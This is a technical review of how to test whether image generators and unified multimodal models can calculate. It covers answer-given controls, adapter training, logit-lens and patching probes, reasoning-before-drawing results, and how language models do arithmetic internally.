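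Lowering the picture quality alone can reduce a model's score almost to zero. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, Hong and Zhou (2026) had image models write out full solutions to 500 competition-style mathematics problems. GPT-Image-1.5 reached the right final answer 52.0% of the time at medium picture quality and 1.1% at low quality. The setting presumably doesn't change the model's mathematical ability, so a tester who tried only the low setting would have badly underestimated that ability. The written steps also got much worse at low quality, though, so illegible digits may not explain the whole drop.

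Hong and Zhou guarded against this by testing whether each model could reproduce Wikipedia passages, cut to between 64 and 512 words, before giving it any reasoning task. Two older models, SDXL and TextDiffuser-2, often produced unrecognisable characters even at 64 words, so the researchers left them out of the reasoning tests. They also measured legibility separately from correctness. In the mathematics solutions of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, 99.6% of the characters were clear, but only 41.9% of the steps were valid. Illegible characters can't account for that many invalid steps, although a test of the whole system doesn't show which part made the mistakes.

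### Writing an answer from the prompt

In the answer-given control, the generator only has to write an answer that the prompt states.

Chu and colleagues first gave four open image editors a little training in this. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the generator's original weights W fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix with 16 columns, and A is a short, wide one with 16 rows. The adapter's rank is 16. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers, while B and A together contain 96,000, about 1% as many. Training ran for 2,500 updates.

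The researchers also trained a separate adapter for each of the benchmark's six tasks, this time without stating the answer. The generator received a card with an empty box, and the target was the same card with the box filled in. Errors inside the box counted more than errors elsewhere.

| Test after training | FLUX.2-klein | FLUX.3-klein | Qwen-Image-2.1 | LongCat-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
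| Write an answer stated in the prompt | 67.3% | 99.0% | 93.0% | 52.5% |
| Copy a new string | 79.5% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Apply a trained rule to a new word | 10.0% | 81.7% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Apply an unseen rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Find a word in a passage with new names | 8.0% | 28.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Answer a question about a new scene | 6.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Solve a new sum | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
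| Solve a sum from the training set | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

FLUX.3-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 could write nearly any answer they were given, so writing isn't what stops them. LongCat-Image-Edit wrote only about half of the supplied answers correctly, so writing remains a serious problem for it, but that can't explain a score of 1.5% on sums.

The unified models were tested on the same control without extra training. Emu3.5 wrote 27.0% of the supplied answers correctly, BAGEL 13.3% and InternVL-U only 1.3%. Because InternVL-U so rarely wrote even a supplied answer correctly, its score of zero on sums is almost no evidence about its arithmetic.

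Chu and colleagues don't report how the editors trained to write supplied answers perform when the prompt doesn't include the answer. Those models can demonstrably fill in the box, so a score of zero from them would be easier to interpret.

### What training on each task changed

The strings in the copying test were random and new, so a generator had to read the characters from the picture and draw them in the box. The untrained editors never did this, but with a small adapter they did it at least four times out of five.

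If these generators could already add, and only trouble with reading and writing had hidden it, similar training on sums should have revealed the ability, but it didn't. One could object that the adapter for sums never learned to read and write properly, since each task had its own adapter. Chu and colleagues also trained on copying first and the harder tasks afterwards, and they report the same pattern but give no scores.

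BAGEL gave a similar result. Its text module got 97% of the sums right when asked to reply in words. The researchers trained its drawing module, alone or together with the text module, to write answers on the card. BAGEL's score stayed between 0% and 1.8% over all the tasks when it wasn't given the answer, but rose from 46.7% to 59.6% on the same 450 items when it was.

FLUX.3-klein learned to do more than copy. After training on five rules, it could write backwards words it had never seen 92% of the time. It can't have memorised those answers, so some part of the system was rearranging the letters. The text encoder may have helped the generator do this, because it also receives the card.

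But FLUX.3-klein scored 0% when the rule on the card was to drop a word's first letter, which was not in the training data, even though this is arguably easier than reversing a word. The model had apparently learned five procedures and how to tell which one to use, but not how to follow written rules in general. With only five rules, it could do well in training without learning that general skill, so training on a hundred would be a fairer test.

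### Where the answer gets lost

Used as chatbots, the four editors' text encoders answered between 83% and 100% of the sums. The generators attached to them answered none.

The encoder may not have had an answer for the generator to use. As a chatbot, the same network writes one token at a time and can use what it has already written, but as an encoder it processes the instruction and the card in a single pass and writes nothing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *EndoCoT* that a single pass is too little for hard problems. Their system runs the encoder several times and feeds one of its output vectors back in at each round. With adapters on both the encoder and the generator, it solved 95% of Sudoku puzzles with 35 given digits. Their training also pushed the encoder's last vector towards a representation of the written solution, so the encoder may have done much of the solving.

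Chu and colleagues' check on what Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder passes to the generator used a method called the logit lens. Each layer of a language model represents a token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. To choose the next word, the model compares the last vector, h, with a stored vector uᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

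The dot product uᵢ · h is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The logit lens applies the same formula to vectors that the model normally uses for something else, which in Qwen-Image-2.1 are the vectors that go to the generator. If the card asks for the capital of Spain, the researcher checks whether the first token of "Madrid" ranks near the top.

The right token was in the top ten for 140 of 150 factual questions, though the generator drew none of the answers. This is good evidence that the encoder's output points towards the answer, but the top ten is a lenient standard. The list for Spain might contain several other cities, and the generator would still have to choose among them. Chu and colleagues also don't specify which of the prompt's many token positions they decoded, and searching all of them would produce more hits by chance.

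The test would be even less informative for sums. Some language models split numbers into single digits, so the first token of 45 would be "4", and a list of ten tokens could include every digit.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a clearly decodable answer need not affect the picture. The logit lens turns vectors into words the way the language model does, but the generator has learned to use the same vectors differently, mostly from captions that describe what to draw. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never access. *The Latin Substrate (2026)*, which used the logit lens to study how language models choose between scripts, treats its results as showing what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of causes.

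A causal test changes the information and checks whether the output changes. In patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see whether the model's answer switches. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* used both decoding and patching to test models that count the objects in a picture. In the final layer, the researchers could accurately decode the count from the objects' vectors, but patching those vectors no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching did change the answer, although the researchers could decode little about the count there.

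Patching would be hard to use on the untrained Qwen-Image-2.1, because a generator that leaves the box empty has no answer to switch. A tester could try it on a version that has learned to copy, by replacing the encoder's output for a card about Spain with its output for a card about France.

Generators can sometimes draw information that the prompt doesn't state, if it reaches them in a suitable form. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, asked unified models questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on. They took the model's internal vector for "animal", rescaled it, and put it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". The model's own generator then drew an elephant. At the best layer, this worked for at least two thirds of the questions in each of the five models tested.

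Just before the unified model Show-o2 gave its answer, the researchers could make the hidden object visible for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24, but for none at layer 27. An encoder may therefore represent an answer at one layer while the generator receives vectors from another. Braun and colleagues also warn that a failure to draw a concept doesn't prove the concept is absent.

Braun and colleagues then tested whether training could make such information easier to draw. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it," the vector for "it" should represent the sandwich. The generators of three models rarely drew the right object from this vector, even though the models often named it correctly in words. Training small adapters on the text layers, with the generator frozen, raised the success rate from 2–11% to 86–94%. Chu and colleagues had less success training adapters on the text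 encoder, or on the connector between encoder and generator, to fill in the cards. The difference may be partly because Braun and colleagues trained the relevant vector directly. Naming an object that the text already mentions is also much easier than adding numbers.

### How much training would be enough

Chu and colleagues tested each editor on 100 sums from its training set, which it had seen about 19 times each. An editor could have answered these from memory, but none got more than 2% right. The low score on new sums is therefore not explained by editors memorising the training sums without learning to calculate. The training had barely taught them anything about sums, which could mean either that the task is very hard for them or that 2,500 updates of a small adapter were too few.

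Results from a related image editor make the second possibility a serious one. In *DiffThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-Image-Edit to draw the solutions to puzzles. It solved no Sudoku before training. Afterwards, it solved 98% of puzzles with 45 given digits, 95% with 40 and 57% with 35. The text encoder is an unlikely source of the digits, because the instruction was just "Solve this Sudoku puzzle" and the language model Qwen3-VL-32B also solved none of these puzzles without training.

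This training also used an adapter, but one of rank 32, and it used far more data. Five passes through 30,000 puzzles in batches of 8 come to 18,750 updates, 7.5 times as many as Chu and colleagues used. When trained on fewer examples, DiffThinker first learned what a solution looks like, such as how to align things with the grid, and only later learned to solve the puzzles. The editors that learned to copy but not to add may have stopped at a similar early stage.

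Model size doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In *LoopFit*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained generator with 0.26 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of Qwen-Image-Edit, and trained it to run some of its layers several times at each denoising step. It solved all 100 test Sudokus with 40 given digits and 99 of 100 with 35. This training covered only Sudoku, which requires reading and writing digits but no addition.

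Training can also stop too early to reveal arithmetic. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion model from scratch to add pictures of letters. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, and the count starts again at zero after 22. U (20) plus H (7) is 27, which wraps round to 4, so the model should draw an E. The researchers kept a tenth of the letter pairs out of the training data.

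In the simplest version, with one fixed picture per letter, the model soon got the training pairs right but stayed near chance on unseen pairs for a long time. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed success known as grokking. Anyone who tested the model before the jump would have concluded that it could only memorise. The image editors hadn't reached the memorising stage on sums, so we can't tell from their scores what might follow it.

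However, more training doesn't always lead to a general skill. In *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to place chess queens so that none attacks another. After training on 4×4 boards, it solved new puzzles of that size perfectly but failed on larger boards. Training on the smallest mazes did help with larger ones.

Chu and colleagues say their results followed the same pattern with more data and a higher rank. This counts against the idea that the training was too short, but they give neither the amounts nor the scores, so it's hard to tell how close their training came to DiffThinker's scale. Their small pixel-only generators did learn arithmetic after millions of examples, so working in pixels isn't the obstacle. The post-training results are therefore good evidence that these editors couldn't already add, but much weaker evidence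 that they couldn't learn to.

### The order of the controls

A tester can avoid most of this ambiguity by starting with the easiest task and adding one demand at a time. The generator first copies a visible string, then writes an answer supplied in the prompt, then applies a simple rule to a new word, and finally calculates.

| Copy | Write a given answer | Apply a rule | Calculate | Most likely explanation |
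|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The generator can't write well enough for the test, so the zero on sums is uninformative. |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | It can write, but it doesn't read the card or doesn't treat it as a task. The zero on sums is still uninformative. |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | It can reproduce visible text but not transform it, so the problem is wider than arithmetic. |
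| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Reading, writing and simple changes to text all work, so calculation is probably what's missing. |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | It calculates, if the sums are new and the conditioning contains no trace of the answers. |

InternVL-U fits the first row. Qwen-Image-2.1 fits the second row before training and roughly the third afterwards. FLUX.3-klein comes closest to the fourth row, at least for the rules it trained on, but it used a different adapter for each task. A stricter test would run all four controls on one set of weights, with strings and answers of the same length in the same font.

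The tester should also record how the generator fails. An empty box, an unreadable scribble and a clear "44" all count as wrong, but only the "44" shows that the generator could identify that the card needed a number and could write one.

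## Does text reasoning inside the same model count as its own?

SenseNova, the unified model that copied strings well but solved only 2% of the sums, solves all of them when it can reason in text before drawing. Its generator apparently can't add, but the same model writes the text that contains the answer. Whether SenseNova calculated the answer therefore depends on whether "SenseNova" means the whole model or only its generator.

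### Three places to draw the boundary

The narrowest definition of the model includes only the generator, the part that makes the pixels. Any text a language model writes then counts as help, even if the two share a network, so a tester has to keep the answer out of that text too. A correct sum under these conditions would show that the generator itself can compute. That claim is at issue when people say that video models reason, or when Zhuge and colleagues ask whether a video model could replace a computer.

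A wider definition counts everything in one set of weights as the model, so text the model writes for itself is its own work, and only outside rewriters and tools count as help. Under this definition, a correct sum shows that the model can be downloaded, run offline and given a printed question, and will produce a picture with the right answer, but it doesn't show which part of the model found that answer.

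The widest boundary includes the whole product, with its rewriters, calculators and searches. Customers can use a score at this level to see how often the service is right.

The boundary between one model and two is not sharp. BAGEL counts as one model, but it has separate "experts" for understanding and for drawing, and Chu and colleagues could train the drawing expert alone. Qwen-Image-2.1 counts as an image generator with a text encoder. But according to Abdulrahman and colleagues, that encoder is Qwen3-VL-8B. This is a complete language model that could write out an answer if a developer enabled this. Both systems join a language model to a generator. The main difference is that BAGEL's developers trained the parts to work together, while developers usually leave a text encoder unchanged.

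### Four models that can reason before they draw

Chu and colleagues gave their question cards to four unified models under three conditions. The models drew an answer directly, drew one after reasoning in text, or received the answer in the prompt.

| Model | Direct | After reasoning in text | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova | 18.7% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| InternVL-U | 0.0% | 12.0% | 1.3% |
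| BAGEL | 0.0% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| Emu3.5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 27.0% |

Almost all of SenseNova's direct score comes from copying, and the model got no more than 5% on any of the other four test sets. When it reasoned first, it scored at least 92% on all five.

The researchers also checked whether each "thought", the text a model writes before drawing, contained the answer. SenseNova's thoughts did so for 290 of 300 items, and the picture was right for 287 of those. Only one of the pictures for the other ten items was right. A generator that gets about a fifth of the items right by itself should get about two of those ten right, so SenseNova's generator seems to have done no better than usual on them.

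We can also use these numbers to check the earlier formula for how often the conditioning contains the answer. With a normal score of 96.0%, an answer-free score of 18.7% and an answer-given score of 99.7%, the formula predicts 95%, and the true share was 97%.

These results are good evidence that SenseNova's pictures depend on its text reasoning, but they aren't quite proof. Only ten items had no answer in the reasoning, and those may just have been harder. Chu and colleagues don't report changing a number in the reasoning to see whether the picture changed with it.

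InternVL-U's thoughts contained the right answer for only 148 of 300 items, and it drew only 36 of those correctly. It got none of the other 152 right, so its overall score was 12%. Oddly, it scored only 1.3% when the prompt stated the answer. Its thoughts must help in some way beyond naming the answer, perhaps because they describe the card or resemble the text it learned to draw from in training. The formula assumes that a generator draws a stated answer equally well whoever wrote the text. That assumption fails here, so the formula gives a share of more than 900%.

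Emu3.5 comes close to a natural deletion test, because in its thinking mode the part that draws never receives the text answer. The model was right 34.3% of the time when answering in text, and it correctly draws answers given in a prompt 27% of the time. If the text answers had reached the part that draws and been drawn equally well, about 9% of the pictures should have been right (0.343 × 0.27), but only 0.5% were. So the text has to reach the generator, and it isn't enough for the same model to have produced the answer.

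BAGEL's result is harder to explain. Its text module answered 83% of 450 items correctly in words, and its generator wrote the answer correctly 13.3% of the time when the prompt supplied it. By the same rough calculation, about 11% of its pictures should have been right after it reasoned in text, but only 0.7% were.

Training didn't solve the problem either. BAGEL's direct score stayed below 2% even when Chu and colleagues trained both of its experts together to write answers on the cards. Joint training should have made it easier for an answer to pass from one expert to the other without written text, but it evidently didn't, at least with the amount they used, which they don't specify.

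### Answers that BAGEL derives but doesn't draw

The reasoning text itself may be part of BAGEL's problem. UReason, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests this by varying how much of the text the generator receives. It has 2,000 prompts, but the results below come from a subset with 100 prompts for each of five tasks. In the arithmetic stories, a correct picture must show the right number of objects, not a written numeral.

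Let P be the original prompt, M the model and I the picture. In the direct setting, the model draws from the prompt:

I = M(P)

In the reasoning-guided setting, it first writes a text R and then draws with both P and R in view:

(R, I) = M(P), where R = (Rₜ, Rₚ)

Rₜ is the working and Rₚ is a final prompt that describes the picture to draw. In the third setting, the researchers discard the original prompt and the working, and the model draws from its final prompt alone:

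I = M(Rₚ)

If text and drawing were well connected inside the model, the last two settings should give similar scores, because both contain the same final prompt. BAGEL's scores differ greatly between the two.

| BAGEL | Arithmetic | Written text | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 9% | 6.6% |
| Reasoning in view | 14% | 11% | 17.8% |
| Own final prompt only | 51% | 86% | 62.6% |
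| Reasoning correct, as text | 94% | 96% | 93.4% |

BAGEL reasoned correctly on 94 of the 100 arithmetic prompts but drew only 14 correct pictures. So for at least 80 prompts, it worked out the right number but drew the wrong picture. A tester who looked only at the pictures would have badly underestimated its arithmetic.

The 51% shows that some of this loss comes from the surrounding text, since BAGEL drew 37 more pictures correctly when it saw only its final prompt. The rest probably comes from drawing, because generators often get the number of objects wrong. In one case, BAGEL's final prompt asked for two green apples on a table and one in a bowl, but BAGEL drew three on the table and one in the bowl. The "written text" task is closer to a symbolic probe because it asks for letters, words or numbers that follow from a rule. On that task, BAGEL drew 86% correctly from the final prompt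 alone, so the surrounding text explains most of the loss.

A further experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this. They kept BAGEL's final prompts fixed and put different working in front of them. The arithmetic score fell from 51% to 15% with BAGEL's own working and to 13% with working from an unrelated prompt. Relevant working lowered the score almost as much as irrelevant working, so errors in the working can't be the main problem.

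The exact cause of the failure is less clear. On average, the generator gave each token of the reasoning more than half as much attention as each token of the final prompt. In one example, BAGEL correctly concluded that a taco should have no sour cream, then drew it with sour cream. Words for things the reasoning has ruled out may still influence the picture. Attention weights are only suggestive, though, because the generator can attend to text that doesn't affect the result.

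All eight models in the study did better when given only their final prompts, by between 7.6 and 44.8 points. This makes it harder to treat a unified model's reasoning and drawing as one process. BAGEL did best when the researchers ran it like a pipeline of two separate models, with one writing a prompt and the other receiving only that prompt. Its generator also did about as well with prompts from two outside language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B, as with BAGEL's own.

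### The same question answered in words and in a picture

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more broadly in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*. They took 2,164 questions from nine sets of text questions covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Seven unified models answered each question in words, then as a picture with white text on a black background. In a control task, the models received the correct answer and only had to draw it. A language model that can read pictures scored each result for correctness from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a 100-point scale.

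BAGEL scored 77.0 in words and 0.2 in pictures. None of the seven models scored above 1.3 in pictures, although four scored above 50 in words. They went straight from question to picture, so these results resemble Chu and colleagues' direct scores.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the models' trouble to difficulty connecting text and images, not to poor drawing. They base this on finding almost no correlation, across items, between how well a model drew a given answer and how well it answered the same question in a picture (0.03 for BAGEL).

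That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Even when given the answer, BAGEL scored only 11.3, the best result of the seven. When nearly every picture scores zero on both tasks, the scores vary too little to reveal much of a correlation. The study does show that these models fail to give the same answer in both forms, but bad drawing could account for much of this. Qwen-Image, which the researchers included for comparison, is more informative. It scored 48.4 when given the answer and 6.5 when given only the question, so drawing can't be its only problem.

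Drawing pictures to help answer questions in words doesn't work much better. In *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had BAGEL and another unified model, Janus-Pro, draw a picture meant to help before answering a visual question in words. Each model's accuracy fell on eight of ten tasks. BAGEL improved on the other two, including questions about whether an object would fit in a given place, where a drawing can show the situation described.

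### An encoder that writes before it encodes

Some researchers have deliberately weakened the boundary between the text module and the generator. In *Think-Then-Generate*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is the language model Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the encoder itself to reason about the request, write a fuller prompt, and encode that prompt for the generator.

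Training had two stages. The encoder first learned from 7,000 requests, for which Gemini 2.5 had written the reasoning and the fuller prompts. The researchers then trained encoder and generator together with reinforcement learning. For each request, the encoder writes several versions of its reasoning, and the generator draws K pictures from each. Version j earns the average score of its pictures:

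rⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ s(xⱼₖ)

where s measures how well picture xⱼₖ matches the original request. Versions that earn more than the average become more likely. The generator's own reward also covers how attractive and physically plausible the pictures are.

On WISE, a set of 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of culture, science, time or space, the original model scored 0.61. Its score rose to 0.65 when it was told to think first, 0.74 after the first stage of training, and 0.79 after joint training. GPT-4o scored 0.80.

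The generator hadn't changed by the time the score reached 0.74, so 13 of the 18 points came from better text alone. The last five are harder to attribute because the encoder and generator were both learning from the same pictures. The encoder may have learned to write text that the generator draws well, while the generator got better at following that text.

This design still produces a prompt that people can read. One of the researchers' example requests is for a teacher at a blackboard explaining how to solve 2x − 4 = 10, with every step shown. A tester could search the fuller prompt for "x = 7", delete it and the steps leading to it, and run the generator again. This test matters more after joint training, which changes both parts.

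### An encoder that imitates a rewriter

Abdulrahman and colleagues remove even the readable prompt. Their method, SubText, trains the text encoder to imitate a rewriter with 32 billion parameters, while the generator stays frozen. The trained encoder represents the bare branches in "a cherry tree in winter" without anyone writing "bare branches".

Training uses two measures of error. For the first, the frozen generator predicts the denoising direction twice from the same noisy picture, once with the plain prompt p and once with the rewritten prompt p′. The encoder E learns to make the first prediction match the second:

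L₁ = average of ‖v(z, σ, E(p)) − v(z, σ, E′(p′))‖²

E′, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, provides the target. The method worked well when the rewriter only added detail, but it recovered just 20% of the rewriter's gain on prompts that required inferring something.

The researchers suspected that the inferred content had nowhere to go, because each of the encoder's output vectors belongs to a word of the plain prompt. They therefore reserved extra positions after the prompt, called slots. For each training prompt, a program pairs every word that the rewriter added with a different slot, choosing the closest overall match. The second measure is the remaining distance between them:

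L₂ = average of (1 − cos(slot, added word))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

With both measures, SubText recovered 41% of the rewriter's gain on reasoning prompts. The generator in this test was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the score is the share of a prompt's requirements that the picture meets. It rose from 37.7% with the original encoder to 43.0% with SubText, while the rewriter reached 50.8%. (These rounded scores give a share of 40%, and the 41% comes from the unrounded ones.)

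On two newer generators, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1, SubText recovered 38% and 58%, respectively. It added only 1% to the time needed to generate a picture, while the rewriter added 64%, so developers have a practical reason to adopt something like it.

### What SubText means for answer-free tests

Neither of the usual tests would work with an encoder like this, because there is no rewriter to switch off and the prompt contains no added words to delete. If the system drew a correct answer when given a plain prompt, the tester might credit the generator with working it out, even though the encoder had supplied some or all of the answer as vectors.

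A tester with access to the weights can still find this out, most simply by putting back the original encoder and seeing how far the score falls. Abdulrahman and colleagues also ran more precise tests that combined parts of the old and new encoders' output. The table shows how much each combination changed the score on reasoning prompts, compared with using only the original encoder.

| Vectors sent to the generator | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
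|---|---|---|
| Everything from SubText | +6.9 points | +6.5 points |
| Only the slots from SubText | +3.4 points | +6.5 points |
| Everything except the slots from SubText | +4.1 points | +3.9 points |
| Everything from SubText, but slots from another prompt | −1.1 points | −5.2 points |

Using slots from the wrong prompt wiped out the gain, so the pictures clearly depend on what the slots contain. This is much like putting a wrong answer in the prompt, except that the wrong content is in vectors. With the slots removed (third row), the score stayed about four points above the original, so some of the added content must be in the vectors for the prompt's own words. Removing the slots therefore may not make the conditioning answer-free.

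None of this is possible with a hosted service that returns only pictures. If a company built such an encoder into its product, switching off the prompt rewriter would not remove the encoder's help, and the company might not consider that help rewriting.

### Whether such a system reasons natively

One argument for calling SenseNova's sums native is that we still give people credit for sums they work out on paper. The small pixel-only generators of Chu and colleagues also needed written steps, and those steps are the reason for saying that they calculate. SenseNova writes its own steps too, but in text tokens, and it would be strange if that difference in notation decided whether the model had done the work.

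The case for SubText is arguably stronger, since no second model runs and no text appears. Its encoder did learn from a rewriter, but the pixel-only generators also learned from worked solutions. The researchers kept every idiom, named thing and topic in one test set out of the training data, and SubText still improved the pictures for those prompts, so it did not just memorise rewrites.

The argument against counting text reasoning as the model's own is that one part of the model writes the notes and another part uses them. A pixel-only generator uses the same network to write its notes and work from them. In SenseNova, the text module finishes the sum before the drawing starts, so the generator only has to copy the result. A calculator could replace the text module here without changing what the generator does, much as outside language models could write BAGEL's prompts.

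SubText also fits this argument. When the researchers plugged the encoder they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into two other generators, it kept about a third of the rewriter's gain without further training. Because this ability moved with the encoder from one generator to another, it belongs to the encoder.

Both arguments are right, but one is about the whole model and the other is about its generator. SenseNova as a whole can do sums, but no one has shown that its generator can. The problem comes when someone uses a score for the whole model as evidence about generators, for example by citing SenseNova's 96.0% to show that image generation can do arithmetic.

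For SubText, the question about sums is still open. The researchers generated most of their reasoning prompts themselves, in 12 categories that include idioms, animal behaviour and physical cause and effect but not arithmetic. Given "17 + 28", an encoder of this kind would have to reach 45 in a single pass, without writing out any steps. Whether training could make that reliable depends on how much arithmetic a language model can do in one pass.

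## Does a language model calculate internally?

A text module that supplies the 45 may work out the sum inside its network, write out steps and work from those, or send the sum to a calculator or code runner. An ordinary text encoder makes a single pass and writes nothing, so it could only work out the sum internally.

### The answer before the first digit

Language models can do easy sums without written steps. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), two versions of one model got 99 and 98 of 100 additions right when they were given no written reasoning. Thirty-six of these additions used two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of such numbers, so the model can hardly have memorised every sum.

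*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model just before it answers. The researchers gave Gemma4-12B, an open model from Google, additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99. Each problem appeared either as text or as a picture of black digits on a white background. They switched off the model's written reasoning and told it to output only a number.

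They then altered the model's internals to test cause. Suppose the model is about to answer 17 + 14, and the researchers have saved its activation (the vector that one layer passes to the next) from another problem, whose answer is 52. At layer 43 of 48, they replace part of the current activation h with the same part of the saved one, h*:

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h* − h)

R consists of 22 directions, out of 3,840 dimensions, that the researchers found by training. The swap changes only those directions. After it, the model wrote the other problem's complete answer (for example, 52 instead of 31) in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or a picture.

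The model arranges numbers the same way for text and pictures, but in different orientations. When the researchers found the directions with text and reused them on pictures of the same operation, or vice versa, the swap had on average 53.2% of its normal effect. Rotating and rescaling the directions first raised this to 91.4%.

The model also has the whole answer ready before it writes the first digit. Nine of the 22 directions largely determine the next digit, while the other 13 barely affect it. The researchers took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only those 13 between them. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, behaved the same way.

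Chu and colleagues used the logit lens to look for answers in an image editor's text encoder. The lens can detect a digit only through the directions the output layer uses for digits, and the 13 directions lie outside those. If the encoder stores numbers as Gemma does, the lens could detect the 4 in 45 and miss the 5.

The experiment shows where Gemma stores an answer, but not how the model produced it. Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement when the model only had to repeat a number. They also used 5,050 problems for each operation, few enough for a large model to have memorised many of them.

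Finding the calculation itself has proved harder. In the post-training study, the researchers also looked for the carry, such as the 1 that moves to the tens column in 17 + 28. They edited activations in two ways, and neither supported a simple account of how the model carries. They point out that the carry may still be somewhere in the network.

*Sketchpad* (2026) got a clearer result on smaller tasks. It tested single steps of addition and multiplication in a small vision-language model with an adapter for arithmetic. The researchers pushed the model's internal state towards its average state for a different answer. Doing this after 20 layers changed the output to the chosen answer in 79 of 80 addition steps and all 80 multiplication steps, but doing it at any point up to layer 15 never did. The model evidently settles the answer to each step within a few layers, which leaves little room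 for a long chain of dependent steps in one pass.

### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Long multiplication needs such a chain. To work out 17 × 28, one starts with 7 × 8 = 56, writes the 6 and carries the 5. The tens column is 1 × 8 + 7 × 2 + 5 = 27, so one writes 7 and carries 2. The hundreds column is 1 × 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 476. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, column k has the running total

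tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the digit to write is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10. With two four-digit numbers, the answer's fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on this task. The models had two layers and learned from 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of those possible. After ordinary training on questions and answers, they got fewer than 1% of the answers right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. They learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle. A 12-layer model did no better.

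Two changes to the training solved the problem. In one, the researchers first trained the model on written steps, then removed a few more tokens from the steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. The model then got every test problem right. In the other, they trained the model to also predict the running total tₖ at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. Neither finished model wrote any steps.

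Bai and colleagues examined the internals of the model that had learned from disappearing steps. A simple linear readout could recover the running totals from its activations far more accurately than from those of the failed model. Changing one digit of the question also affected the digits of the answer that it should. They did not swap activations as Juan and colleagues did, so their account of which parts store which products is less certain. But they did test their explanation of the failure. They predicted that the model lacked the running total, and when they added a training signal for it, the failure went away.

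*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the distant connections come from writing the problem as a single line. When the problem is laid out as a two-dimensional grid of products, multiplication needs only steps between neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. This is relevant to image generators, which already work in two dimensions, but here the researchers chose the grid and designed the network to suit it.

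State-of-the-art systems no longer fail at four-digit multiplication, although a University of Chicago news article about the work by Bai and colleagues says they do.

### Accuracy falls as the work grows

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested how well current models multiply. They created 10,000 problems and presented each as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. They measured difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in both factors times the number of nonzero digits. For 17 × 28 it is 4 × 4 = 16, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 64.

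For every model, they fitted a curve of accuracy against load. The table gives the load at which the curve falls to 50%.

| Model | Numerals as text | Numerals as an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 75.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't in the table because it made no mistakes up to a load of 100, the limit of the original test. In a longer test, it began making mistakes at a load of around 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

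The small differences between text and images suggest that reading isn't the main difficulty. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. Balter and colleagues offer a simple model of the decline in which each small operation fails with probability p, so a problem with N operations is solved with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At a 2% failure rate, 30 operations all succeed about 55% of the time, and 60 operations about 30%. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even when a language model has the method.

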